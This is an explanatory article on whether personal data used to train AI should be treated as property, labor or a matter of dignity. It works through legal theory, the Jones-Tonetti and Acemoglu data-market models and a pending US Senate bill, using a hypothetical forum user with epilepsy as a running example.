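# Personal Data as Property, Labor or a Matter of Dignity in the Economics of AI

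## What data about people goes into AI, and who has a claim on it?

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether that person supplied it or someone else observed or inferred it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems use a great deal of it as training data, meaning the text, images, recordings and records of behavior from which an AI model learns. They pay few of the people who wrote the texts, appear in the images or left the records. Economists, lawyers and politicians disagree about what the companies owe these people. Some want people to own data about themselves and be free to sell it. Others see producing data as work that should be paid. A third group, most influential in Europe, sees control over personal data as part of the respect due to every person and would keep some of it off the market.

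### The main kinds of training data

Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn partly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts a typical training set at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody reads that much material before it is used, and private details are included with the rest. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. The collection's curators had used a tool to blur faces, but the auditors estimated that it missed at least 100 million.

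Common Crawl does not collect pages behind a login, so it misses much of social media. The platforms that hold those posts can train on them or license them to others. Meta says it trains on posts, photos and captions from its products, but not private messages. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for $60 million a year.

Conversations with chatbots are a newer source. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from six American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot because the company's written policies did not mention the subject. Anthropic had asked users to opt in until it reversed its default in the autumn of 2025. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported that most major chatbots still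 trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out. Developers generally exclude business customers' chats unless the customers agree. Chats can be more revealing than a form or a search query, since a person asking about an illness will often explain how they got it.

Records of behavior capture what people do, even when they don't intend to write or say anything. In 2026 Meta began logging its own employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models everyday computer skills, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the program after an engineer discovered that staff across the company could access the logs, which included private conversations. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained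 any model on the logs.

Finally, developers commission new data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe two versions of this trade. Firms such as Scale AI pay crowd workers to label existing material, and Mercor, with annual recurring revenue of $450 million, hires experts by the hour to write specialized examples. Unlike almost everyone in the other groups, these workers are normally paid for their data, usually through a platform that keeps a fee.

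### Personal data and copyright

Suppose a woman called Ruth has epilepsy. For ten years she has posted under a nickname on a public forum for people with the condition. She has written about 300,000 words there, and many of her posts describe her brother, who has it too. She also asks a chatbot about side effects and a dispute with her employer. The forum licenses its archive to an AI developer. The chatbot company trains on her conversations because she never changed the default setting.

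Copyright protects original expression and belongs at first to whoever created it. Data protection law protects the person the information is about, whoever wrote it down. Ruth's posts fall under both because she wrote them and they reveal her health. Her brother has a data protection interest in the posts about him but no copyright in them. Hong and colleagues similarly distinguish the data subject, whose face is in a photograph, from the photographer, who usually owns the copyright and may have uploaded the picture without asking the subject.

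| Kind of data | Personal data? | Under copyright? | Who might have a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text and images | Often | Usually, until the term expires | The writer or photographer; the person described or shown |
| Posts on platforms | Usually, even under a nickname, if someone could trace it | Usually, unless very short or routine | The poster; people mentioned; the platform, through its terms of service |
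| Chatbot conversations | Usually | Sometimes, for a user's own longer writing | The user; people the user discusses |
| Records of behavior | Yes, if traceable to a person | Rarely | The person observed |
| Data made to order | Sometimes, as with a recorded voice | Often, but contracts tend to pass it to the buyer | The worker, mainly through the contract |

The distinction determines what a developer has to do. The OECD's *Rethinking AI data* explains that copyright holders in the European Union can opt out of commercial AI training. To use personal data there, a developer needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or the firm's "legitimate interests", which allow use without consent after weighing them against the person's interests. These rules apply even to information anyone can read online. California's privacy act, the most comprehensive in the United States, excludes most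 personal information that is already public, so Ruth's forum posts would have much weaker protection there than in Europe.

The distinction also affects who gets paid. Publishers and platforms can collect copyrights and license them, which is how the big content deals work. Data protection law gives Ruth ways to object to the use of her data, but no way to charge for it. A collection of keystrokes is personal data but not a creative work, so there is nothing for a copyright licence to cover.

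### Why data is an unusual good

Most goods are rival, in the sense that one person's use leaves less for others. Data is nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast a kilogram of rice, gone once someone eats it, with a million labeled images, on which any number of firms can train at once. They write a firm's output as

Y = D^η × L

where L is labor, D is data and η (eta) measures how much data matters. A firm that doubles its workforce doubles its output without gathering any more data, because the new workers use the same data as the old ones. If it doubles its data as well, output more than doubles: with η at 0.1, a value picked only for illustration, it rises about 2.14 times. Larger pools of data therefore favor larger operations, and society may gain when many firms share one pool. Jones and Tonetti's example is software for diagnosing skin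 cancer, which would improve if every developer could learn from every hospital's images instead of each hospital keeping its own.

Because data is nonrival, Ruth still has her posts after the developer copies them, and the forum can license them to someone else next year. But she may lose control over who learns of her illness, and a share of any money made from the model. Nonrivalry has practical limits. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that data goes stale, and that test questions lose their value as a measure of a model once they leak into training sets. Buyers will also pay more for exclusive access. Data is hard to sell in small lots, because buyers cannot judge its quality without seeing it, and once they have seen it they can copy it.

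Data is worth most in bulk. Ruth's 300,000 words come to roughly 400,000 tokens, which is one part in 500,000 of the smallest typical training set and one part in 50 million of the largest. Removing her posts would make no detectable difference to a model, but there would be no model if everyone's were removed.

Much data also describes several people at once. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Adam, a former gang member, willingly posts pictures of his tattoos to a website for enthusiasts and marks them as gang-related. A company trains a recognition system on the site's images, and police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo but was never asked for his consent. Similarly, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data from the 270,000 people who had downloaded an app and obtained about 87 million profiles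 through their Facebook connections. Economists call it a data externality when one person's data affects others by revealing something about them. Ruth's posts affect her brother in this way and, more weakly, everyone with epilepsy about whom a model might someday make a guess.

### Three framings of Ruth's claim

Under the property framing, people should own data about themselves and be able to license or sell it. The developer would have to ask Ruth, who could name a price or refuse. Viljoen writes that supporters expect ownership to give people control over their data, let bargaining settle how much of it firms use, and spread the wealth it creates more widely. Besides what she wrote, Ruth would own a log of her movements or a company's guess about her health. It is less clear who would own the post about her brother's seizures.

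The labor framing, also known as data as labor, treats Ruth's posts and her corrections of a chatbot's mistakes as productive work. The developer therefore owes her pay and the protections of work, such as the ability to bargain together with others. Advocates including the economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner argue that people get too little for their data, a key input to the technology business, perhaps because a few large firms face millions of scattered suppliers. Viljoen calls both this proposal and ownership "propertarian" because either would turn data into income for the individual. The two can still lead to different results, since Ruth's case for wages is strong for her posts but weak for facts that a company inferred about her while she did nothing.

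The dignity framing holds that control over personal data is part of respect for the person, so some of that control may not be sold or waived. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls personal data "rights-laden emanations of the person" and rejects treating them as tradable commodities. Under this framing, the developer mostly owes Ruth restraint. It should tell her what it plans to do, accept her refusal, and keep to certain limits even if she has signed them away. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts much of this into law, with rights to see, correct and erase one's data and to object to its use. Some use of Ruth's chats is still allowed. An inalienable right is one that its holder cannot sell or permanently give up, but Ruth can let a developer use her data while keeping the right to change her mind.

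### Three ways to protect an entitlement

An older piece of legal theory makes these positions easier to compare. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argued that the law makes two separate decisions about any conflict of interests. It decides who holds the entitlement, say to pollute or to breathe clean air, and then how to protect it. They described three forms of protection:

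- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, anyone may take the entitlement who pays a value set by an outside body such as a court.
- Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it, even to a willing buyer.

All three rules can apply to the same thing. The owner of a house can sell it by agreement, the state can take it for a road and pay compensation, and a sale made while the owner was drunk does not count.

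They justified liability rules by the cost of bargaining. In one example, a tract of land has 1,000 owners, who each value their parcel at $8,000. A town of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to turn the tract into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the town and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so everybody could gain from a sale. But if enough owners hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus, the total asking price passes $10 million and the town gets no park. Compulsory purchase at an official price solves this, but an owner who is attached to the land may get less than it is worth to them.

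Unlike the town, an AI developer can leave out any single contributor, so Ruth cannot hold up the project the way a landowner can. The developer's difficulty is finding and bargaining with millions of people, which could easily cost more per person than each person's words are worth to it.

The property framing implies a property rule, and the dignity framing implies inalienability, at least for the most sensitive data. Under a liability rule, developers would take the data they need and pay for it afterwards at a set rate. A data dividend, in which firms that profit from collective data fund payments to the public or spending on its behalf, comes close to this, although the payments need not be tied to any individual's loss. The labor framing combines a property rule with inalienability. Workers agree to a wage, as under a property rule, but in most countries they cannot sign away the minimum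 wage or basic safety protections.

Calabresi and Melamed also gave reasons for banning some sales that are relevant to Ruth. One is harm to third parties too numerous to bargain for themselves, as when a landowner sells to a polluter. Her brother, and Ben with his tattoo, are in the same position as the polluter's neighbors. Another is that people sometimes choose badly under pressure or temptation. They also warned that every ban on selling makes some people richer and others poorer, whatever reason its supporters give. If the law forbids Ruth to sell her chats but still lets the developer use them for free, she loses the income without gaining any control, so inalienability protects her only if the law also limits what others may take.

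Who initially holds an entitlement matters as much as the rule protecting it, because entitlements tend to stay with their first holder when bargaining is expensive. Chatbot companies today may use a conversation unless the user objects.

Two tests show whether a framing makes a practical difference. A framing passes the acquisition test if it changes how developers get their data, whether by making them ask first, drop a source, delete what they hold, or pay for what they used to scrape. It passes the value test if the money ends up with different people. A framing can pass one test and fail the other. If a court ruling forced the developer to license the forum's archive, the developer would acquire Ruth's posts differently, but the whole fee could still go to the forum's owners. A tax-funded dividend would pay Ruth without changing the scraping.

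## What would change if people owned their data?

Under the property framing, a developer has to buy Ruth's data on terms she accepts. This idea is about thirty years older than today's chatbots. Its first advocates worried about junk mail, credit files and telemarketing, and they favored ownership mainly because they thought it would protect privacy better than regulation had.

### From mailing lists to a presidential platform

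Kenneth Laudon, a professor of information systems at New York University, drew up the most detailed early plan. In *Markets and Privacy* (1993, later version 1996), he argued that companies invade privacy too much, just as factories pollute too much, because other people bear part of the cost. A company that bought a mailing list paid nothing to the people on it, who then had to open the letters and answer the phone calls. If it had to pay them, it would buy fewer lists.

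Laudon's remedy was a National Information Market. A credit card company could still use a customer's history to approve her next purchase, but it could pass that history to others only by selling it on the market, in baskets covering about 1,000 people each. Every participant would have an account that received a percentage of each sale. The law would set a minimum percentage, individuals could ask for more, and anyone could block sales of their information. Since few people would have time to manage all this, he expected "information fiduciaries" to do it for a fee, much as banks look after deposits. A federal commission would police the trade.

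Companies argued that a single record is worth nothing until they combine it with others, so the value belongs to the companies. Laudon (1997), in *Extensions to the Theory of Markets and Privacy*, answered that a thief who repairs and repaints a stolen car adds value to it but still does not own it. American courts already let celebrities charge for commercial use of their image, and Laudon cited this as a precedent for giving ordinary people the same right over their "data images."

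The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied the argument to the internet in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He preferred a property rule to a liability rule because it lets a person who cares unusually strongly about privacy hold out for more than a court would award. Lessig expected software to handle the negotiation. Users would set their preferences once, and the browser would compare them with each website's practices.

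Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, campaigned on the idea when he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. His platform called for treating data as a property right. People could find out what companies held about them and opt out of collection, and those who chose to share would receive part of the money their data earned. Yang then founded the Data Dividend Project to press for such payments. He promised voters an income from their data, whereas Laudon had wanted a price on data so that companies would use less of it, and had predicted that most people would be offered too little to bother selling.

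### What a license would have to settle

Laudon left open whether people would hand over their information or only a right to use it, which uses that right would include and for how long, and how anyone could keep track. These questions are harder to answer for AI than for mailing lists.

Ruth already holds the copyright in her posts on the epilepsy forum, so owning them as data would add little beyond a stronger position against the forum's terms of service. Ownership would matter more for things copyright doesn't cover, such as a log of when she visits or a company's guess about how severe her illness is. A license to a developer would need to list these items and specify whether the developer may train one model or any number. A one-year license works for a mailing list but is awkward for training, because a model keeps what it learned from Ruth's posts after the developer deletes its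 copy. She would probably have to charge once, before training, or bargain for a share of later revenue.

She would also have to decide who else may use the data. In the model of data ownership built by Jones and Tonetti, the Stanford economists who stress that data is nonrival, consumers have two licenses to sell. One lets the company that recorded the data use it, and the other lets a middleman bundle the data and sell it to every other firm. Ruth could let her chatbot company train on her conversations, for example, and separately license them to its competitors.

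### Why firms hoard data that consumers would sell

That second license is the heart of their case. In the model, the data available to a single firm is

D = [a·x + (1 − a)·s·N] × Y

where Y is the firm's output (each sale produces one piece of data) and N is the number of firms. The firm uses a share x of the data about its own customers, and every other firm's data reaches it in the proportion s. The weight a sets how much its own data matters compared with everyone else's. N multiplies only the shared part, because each firm can learn from the customers of all the others. If nobody shares, s is zero and the whole second term vanishes.

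Suppose Tesla owns the data that its cars record. It uses all of the data, since the loss of privacy falls on the drivers. It sells little, because competitors that know more about its business are more likely to displace it. With the values Jones and Tonetti chose, a firm that sold all its data would run a 20% risk each year of losing its business. Shareholders would lose a great deal if that happened, so firms sell only 13% of their data. Society would lose much less, because a new owner would go on making the same product.

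If drivers own the data, they have no reason to protect Tesla from Waymo, and only concern for their own privacy holds them back. The share that would be best for society is

s = √[(1/κ) × η/(1 − η)]

where η, as before, measures how much data matters to production and κ (kappa) measures how much people dislike having firms see their data. Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06 and κ at 0.2, which makes sharing everything with everyone as bad as losing 10% of one's consumption. The formula then gives 56%. Consumers who own their data follow almost the same formula, except that the term inside the root shrinks by a quarter, and they sell 49%. They sell slightly too little because firms with some monopoly power value data at less than it is worth to society, and so offer too low a price.

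| Who controls the data | Share reaching other firms | Consumption per person (model units) | Welfare compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 45.3 | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 44.7 | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 40.7 | 92.5% |
| Firms, but the law bans sales | 0% | 22.4 | 39.6% |

The welfare column already includes the benefit of privacy. A ban on data sales gives people privacy worth about 3% of their consumption, but each firm can then learn only from its own customers, and the resulting loss of output is many times larger than that benefit. Jones and Tonetti say that a right to opt out of data sales could work much like a ban, since people who give up privacy and earn nothing from it have every reason to refuse. This is their main objection to privacy laws that let people refuse the sale of their data but give them no way to charge for it.

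These figures illustrate how the forces in the model interact and are not forecasts. The value of η comes from what Jones and Tonetti call a casual guess, that data accounts for no more than 5% of the economy. The ranking of consumer ownership above firm ownership is more robust than the size of the gap. They widely varied the strength of privacy concerns and of firms' fear of displacement. Firm ownership did better only when firms had little to fear from competitors and people cared a great deal about privacy, and then by less than 1%.

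The model supports changing how firms get data, but it is much less encouraging about payment. Its consumers earn about 4.8% of total output by selling data, and firms anticipate this and raise their prices by the same 4.8%. In *Consumers should own their data*, a summary for general readers, Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that buyers would pay more for a Tesla and could make up the difference by selling their driving data. In their account, people end up better off because the cars improve. The model can't show whether data ownership would move money from shareholders to users, because its single representative household also owns the firms.

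### What the result rests on

In economics, the Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing, it makes no difference who owns something at the start, because the parties will trade until it reaches whoever values it most. Tesla could offer drivers a discount for exclusive rights to their data, many would accept, and Tesla would hoard the data again. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that consumers cannot promise to sell to only one firm. In practice, the law would have to ban exclusive licenses as well as create ownership, and buyers of training data are willing to pay extra for exclusivity.

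Selling also has to be cheap, and the model assumes middlemen that cost nothing to run and make no profit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this condition to India's data protection law, which gives individuals control through consent. On its reading, the law produces the model's gains only if consent works as a cheap license that people can grant widely. India's Account Aggregator framework, which lets people share their financial records with firms of their choice, is an attempt to lower that cost. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, by contrast, expect individual ownership to make efficient pooling difficult. The disagreement is largely about transaction costs, since ownership spreads data widely when sales are costless but may keep it from being shared when several million people must each negotiate.

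The model also leaves out data externalities. It assumes that a person's data reveals nothing about anyone else, so each consumer weighs the whole loss of privacy from a sale. If Ruth sold her posts about her brother, she would collect the payment while he lost some of his privacy. A buyer who can learn about her from other people's data also has less reason to pay her much. Jones and Tonetti cite an experiment in which most of the MIT students surveyed handed over three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza. They present it as a sign that people part with private information for small rewards, but the information belonged, in the ordinary sense, to the friends.

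Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that their model also leaves out the possibility that firms use data against the people it describes, by charging them more or refusing them insurance. For someone with epilepsy, this risk may be the main reason to keep data private, and a general dislike of being observed does not capture it.

Finally, the gains depend on one firm's data being useful to others. If it is not, the weight a equals 1 and the shared part of the formula disappears. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that the conclusions depend on how the model defines data and rivalry. Chat logs fit the definition well, since each company keeps its own and a competitor would probably learn something from them. The open web fits badly because any developer can already train on the pages in Common Crawl without buying them, so that data already has the wide use that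 consumer ownership is supposed to bring about. Giving people ownership of their public posts could improve their privacy and might earn them something, but it would more likely reduce the use of that data than increase it.

### Resale, shared facts and weak bargaining

Lawyers had doubts about data ownership well before economists modeled it. In *Privacy As Intellectual Property?*, Samuelson (2000) pointed out that a buyer of property can normally resell it. This suits cars and land, but it could defeat the purpose of owning data about oneself. Ruth might gladly license her posts to a company building a tool that predicts seizures, but be appalled if that company sold them to an insurer. Samuelson preferred to borrow from trade secret rules, under which someone who receives information for one purpose may not use it for another.

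A sale can also strengthen the buyer's position. Solove, another legal scholar, warns in *Privacy as Property?* that companies may feel freer to use data widely once they have "purchased" it. *Data as Property?* (2020), an essay in the magazine Phenomenal World, describes how US immigration authorities bought access to a database of phone locations, gathered through weather and game apps, and used it to find and arrest people. They might have needed a warrant to demand the same records directly from phone carriers or app companies. Paying the phones' owners when the apps collected the data would not have prevented this, and would have made the trade look more legitimate.

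Ownership is also hard to assign when facts describe several people. If Ruth alone owns the post about her brother's seizures, she can sell his medical history. If they own it jointly, each can block the other, and a family photograph or a group chat would need the agreement of everyone in it. Neither arrangement covers people who do not appear in the data, such as other patients a model later makes guesses about. Consent at the time of sale also cannot cover uses that nobody has thought of yet. *Data as Property?* mentions people who tagged their friends in online photos in 2009, with no idea that companies working for the police would use such pictures for facial recognition nine years later.

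Companies and consumers also bargain from unequal positions. Schwartz (2004), in *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data*, imagines two consumers, Marc, who cares a lot about his privacy, and Katie, who does not. In a working market Marc would get more for his data, because he would refuse a low offer. In the actual market companies offer both of them the same take-it-or-leave-it terms, and sometimes collect their data without their knowledge. Competition does not fix this, because shoppers notice prices far more readily than privacy terms, so a firm that charges more to cover the cost of treating data better will lose customers. Economists call this a lemons equilibrium, after the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will not pay extra for good ones. Most people also leave default settings alone.

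All of this describes AI chatbots well twenty years later. A property right would give Ruth something to sell, but she would still face a standard contract and a default chosen by the company. *Community by Design* (2025) notes that even early advocates of paying people for data, such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, came to think that individuals lack the bargaining power to use such rights on their own.

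### Ownership without free resale

Schwartz, a law professor, agreed with most of the criticism but still favored treating personal data as property. He rejected Samuelson's premise that owning something must include the right to sell it outright. Copyright is property, yet American law lets authors cancel certain transfers of their copyright after 56 years, even if they agreed not to. He also thought the critics were defending a poor status quo, since companies were already trading personal data on a large scale and refusing to call it property would not stop them.

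Schwartz's alternative is a limited right he calls "hybrid inalienability." A person may hand over data for a first use, but any further use or transfer to an unaffiliated company requires new consent. In his example, Ruth orders Star Trek memorabilia by phone, and the seller may use her details to process the order. It must ask her again before passing them to another company for an unrelated purpose. She cannot sign this protection away in advance. The restriction attaches to the data, so it also binds later holders who never dealt with her. A digital tag, like a barcode, would show them which uses are allowed.

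Schwartz prefers an opt-in rule, which requires companies to ask first, because it pushes the better-informed party to explain itself. A 1999 US banking privacy law took the opposite approach and let banks share customers' information unless the customers objected. This gave banks a strong incentive to write notices that confused people into doing nothing. But Schwartz doubts that opt-in is enough, since a customer who needs a checking account will agree to almost anything. He therefore adds a right to withdraw consent, damages fixed by statute to make lawsuits worthwhile, and public bodies to police the market.

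The judge and economist Richard Posner had objected in 1978 that asking every magazine subscriber for permission to sell a mailing list would cost more than the list is worth. Schwartz replied that the trade in personal data was already lucrative and that asking could be as simple as a box on a website. The margin is thin by his own figures, since marketers paid about $80 per thousand names, or eight cents each. A company that already has an account with Ruth can ask her permission for less than that, but a developer working from a web archive would first have to find out who she is.

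Under Schwartz's rule, the forum could host Ruth's posts but could not license them to an AI developer without asking her. The rule is less clear for the chatbot company, which would surely argue that improving its own product is part of the use she first agreed to. Training also undermines his scheme, which depends on tags staying with the data. A tag can be copied along with a dataset, but a trained model doesn't keep it, so a developer that ignored the tag would have to retrain the model to undo the use.

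The gains Jones and Tonetti describe come from letting data reach every firm that could use it, while Schwartz's protections require each new recipient to ask the person for permission. The two can be combined only if asking takes almost no time or money. Schwartz also notes that the economic case for repairing the market does not depend on who keeps the gains. An efficient market could leave most of the money with the companies.

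### The Senate's version

The closest thing to such a right in recent American legislation is the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (S.2367), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on July 21, 2025. The bill would create a tort rather than declare data to be property. People could sue anyone who uses, collects or sells their data without "express, prior consent", and the covered uses include training generative AI.

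The bill's definition of data is broader than either copyright or most privacy laws. It covers anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific person, inferences and predictions used to build a profile, and works that an individual created and holds the copyright to. It makes no exception for information that is already public. Ruth could sue over her posts, her chats, or a company's guess about her health. Her brother could sue over the posts that describe him, because the bill gives each person a separate claim over shared facts. The definition might also apply to a newspaper that names someone in a story, and Schwartz had warned that the constitutional protection of free speech limits how far such rights can restrict journalism.

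A successful plaintiff could recover actual damages, three times the profits made from the data, or $1,000, whichever is greatest. The court could also award punitive damages and order the company to stop. One person's share of a model's profits is tiny, so most people would rely on the $1,000. If 60,000 people sued and won, companies would owe them at least $60 million, as much as Google pays Reddit in a year for its users' posts.

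The bill also restricts what people can give away, much as Schwartz proposed. Consent does not count if a company makes it a condition of using a product and the data use goes beyond what the product reasonably needs. The chatbot company could not require Ruth to accept training in order to use the chatbot, and might have to offer her something in return, such as a cheaper subscription. A company that wanted to share her data would have to ask her separately from its terms of service and name each recipient. Agreements that force people into private arbitration or bar them from suing as a group would have no effect if signed before the dispute arose.

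Naming every recipient would protect Ruth from unwelcome resale, but it would also make the broad license in Jones and Tonetti's model nearly impossible to sell, since a middleman seldom knows all its future buyers. Senator Hawley's office promised in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* to stop AI companies from "stealing" creative work, but the bill doesn't require developers to pay for consent. Developers would have to ask first, but if enough people consented for free, the money would be distributed as it is now.

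The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. That was still the latest action in June 2026, according to Modern Action's tracking page, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will then have to introduce it again.

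## Why is one person's data worth so little to a buyer?

Laudon's market and Yang's promised income both depend on personal data selling for enough to matter. Economists have found two reasons to expect a very low price, even if ownership is clear and trading is easy. First, other people's data already reveals a good deal about Ruth, so she has less to protect and will accept less for her own. Second, a developer that already has millions of similar texts gains little from hers, so it will offer less.

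### How other people's data lowers Ruth's price

Jones and Tonetti found that firms share too little data, but their model left out data externalities. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) included them in *Too Much Data* and found that markets can lead to too much sharing.

In their model, a platform earns money by predicting something about each user, such as how much she would pay for a product or how ill she is. They call this the user's type. Types vary across users with variance σ², and at the start the platform knows only the average. Each user holds data equal to her type plus random noise with variance 1. Types can be correlated, and when they are, one person's data helps to predict another's type.

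The central quantity is leaked information, which measures how far the platform's data improves its guess about a person:

leaked information = σ² − (average squared error of the platform's best guess)

The measure of what the platform knows about a person is zero when the platform knows nothing particular about her, and it would reach σ² if the platform knew her type exactly. It counts everything the platform can work out about her, whoever supplied the data. The more others have already shared, the less one more person's data adds.

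Each unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform and costs the user v, her value of privacy. She bears that cost whether or not she sold anything herself. The platform makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Since payments only move money between the two sides, the effect on everyone together is

total surplus = sum over all users of (1 − v) × (leaked information about that user)

The "first best" is the set of sharing decisions that maximizes this sum. If nobody's data revealed anything about anyone else, everyone with v below 1 should share and everyone with v above 1 should not. When types are correlated, some people who don't mind sharing should still hold back, because their data would expose others who mind a lot.

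The market ignores that last point. The platform has to pay a user only for the privacy she gives up by her own decision:

price = v × (leaked information if she sells − leaked information if she does not)

If other people have already exposed her, the two amounts in the brackets are close together and the price is low.

### Ruth and her brother

Suppose the users are Ruth and her brother, and the platform wants to predict how severe each one's epilepsy is. Severity has a variance of 1 for each of them, and each has a v of 1.5, meaning they value their privacy at 1.5 times what the information is worth to the platform. In the first best, the outcome with the greatest total benefit, neither shares.

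If their types were unrelated, the market would produce the right outcome. Ruth's data would halve the platform's error and leak 0.5. She would ask 0.75 (1.5 × 0.5) for data worth 0.5 to the platform, so there would be no sale.

Now let the correlation be 0.9. If only her brother sells, his data leaks 0.9² ÷ 2 = 0.405 about Ruth. Her own data would add

(1 − 0.405)² ÷ (2 − 0.405) = 0.222

which brings the total to 0.627. She will therefore accept 1.5 × 0.222, or about 0.33, and her brother is in the same position. Each of them loses privacy worth about 0.94 in return. The platform gets information worth 1.25, pays out 0.67 and keeps 0.59. Total surplus is about −0.63, so closing this market would be an improvement. With this correlation the platform can profitably buy from both of them until v reaches about 2.8.

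Asking for Ruth's consent does not protect her here. If she refuses while her brother sells, she loses 0.61 and receives nothing. If she sells too, she loses 0.94 and receives 0.33, so she is 0.61 worse off either way. She values what she loses by selling at nearly three times the price, though someone watching her sell might conclude that she cares little about her privacy. Cheap sales of data, like the MIT students' trade for pizza, are therefore weak evidence of how much people value their privacy.

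The outcome depends on what Ruth and her brother expect of each other. At a price of 0.33, Ruth would refuse if she thought her brother would refuse, because selling alone would do her 0.75 of harm. At any price between 0.33 and 0.75, both selling and both refusing are stable outcomes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets its preferred outcome, in which both sell. This assumption affects who gets the money more than it affects the harm. The platform could use a tactic economists call divide and conquer, paying Ruth 0.75, which she would accept whatever her brother did, and then offering him 0.33. It would keep 0.17 instead of 0.59, and total surplus would still be −0.63.

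Most groups mix people who care about privacy with people who do not, like Schwartz's Marc and Katie. Katie will sell her data, and if she resembles Marc, her sale exposes him. When many people like Katie sell, even a weak resemblance to Marc is enough. Suppose ten people value privacy at v = 0.9 and always sell, while ten others value it at v = 5. If the correlation within each group is 0.05, the formulas in *Too Much Data* show that a correlation of 0.08 between the groups is enough to make total surplus negative. The paper's main results also hold if the platform does not know how much each person values privacy or exactly how their types are related.

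### Competition, taxes and a trusted mediator

The lack of a rival buyer explains at most part of the low price. Acemoglu and colleagues modeled two platforms that both offer prices before users choose which to join. Competition can raise prices somewhat, because users may split into smaller groups, where fewer people's data reveals information about them. But sellers still have no reason to count the harm they do to others, and a rival can gain by luring away people who care little about privacy and buying data that exposes people who care a lot. Users who split up also lose the benefit of being on the same network. Competition does better than monopoly in some cases, for instance when people value a shared network so much that they would all leave a bad platform together, but worse in others.

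A tax on data sales could achieve the efficient outcome if the rate varied from person to person. This is impractical because the tax authority would need to know how much each person values privacy and whose data reveals information about whom. A single high rate would shut down the market, which helps when total surplus is negative but also stops sales that benefit everyone.

They propose a trusted mediator that collects users' data, removes whatever would help predict the people who refuse to sell, and passes the rest to the platform. (Mathematically, it multiplies the data by the inverse of the users' covariance matrix.) If Ruth refuses, the platform learns nothing about her, whatever her brother does. In the worked case, neither would accept less than the information is worth to the platform, so neither would sell, and total surplus would be zero instead of −0.63. In general, surplus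 with the mediator is never negative and never lower than without it.

The drawback is that the mediator must hold the data of people who refuse, or it could not tell what to remove. A simpler rule would let people decide whether a company may use others' data to target them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which covers guesses about a person, is a partial step towards this.

### What happens as more people join

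Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022), in *The economics of social data*, asked what happens to payments as the number of people grows. An intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. Consumers lose when the producer can tell how much they would pay. As in the case of Ruth and her brother, each one receives compensation only for what her own data adds:

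payment = 3/8 × (G with her data − G without it)

An intermediary that buys people's data and resells it earns more if it removes names and sells only the overall pattern of demand, because named data costs much more to buy. Without names, each additional person changes that pattern less and less, so one person's data is worth little to a buyer.

The table applies their formulas to consumers who know exactly what they would pay. It covers the case where half the variation in willingness to pay is common to everyone and half is personal.

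| Consumers | Paid to each | Paid to all of them | Paid by the producer | Kept by the intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0375 | 0.375 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00375 | 0.375 | 12.63 | 12.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.000375 | 0.375 | 125.13 | 124.75 |

In the market of 1,000, each consumer loses about 0.19 because the data helps the producer set more profitable prices, and is paid 0.0004. Bergemann and colleagues show that the total paid to consumers stays below a fixed ceiling however many join, while the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to their number. If tastes are similar enough, a large dataset can cost less in total than a small one. Divide-and-conquer payments raise the total, but it still grows only with the logarithm of the number of consumers.

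Two of their results are more encouraging. First, if the intermediary sells data with names attached, payments do not shrink to zero, because only Ruth can reveal what is specific to her. Second, the externality can be positive. Suppose patients have different needs but all misjudge a treatment in the same way. Pooled data lets each of them correct the shared error, so Ruth gains when others share. But the market may then produce too little sharing, because the intermediary cannot profit from data that would help everyone.

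### From predicting people to training models

These economic models describe buyers who profit from knowing about particular people, as an insurer would. A developer that trains a language model on Ruth's posts mostly wants general patterns, such as how people describe a seizure or what they ask about a new drug, so that the system can answer anyone's questions. Her brother suffers the harm described in the economic models only if somebody uses the posts, or the system trained on them, to find out about him. The conclusion that markets share too much data therefore does not necessarily apply to AI training.

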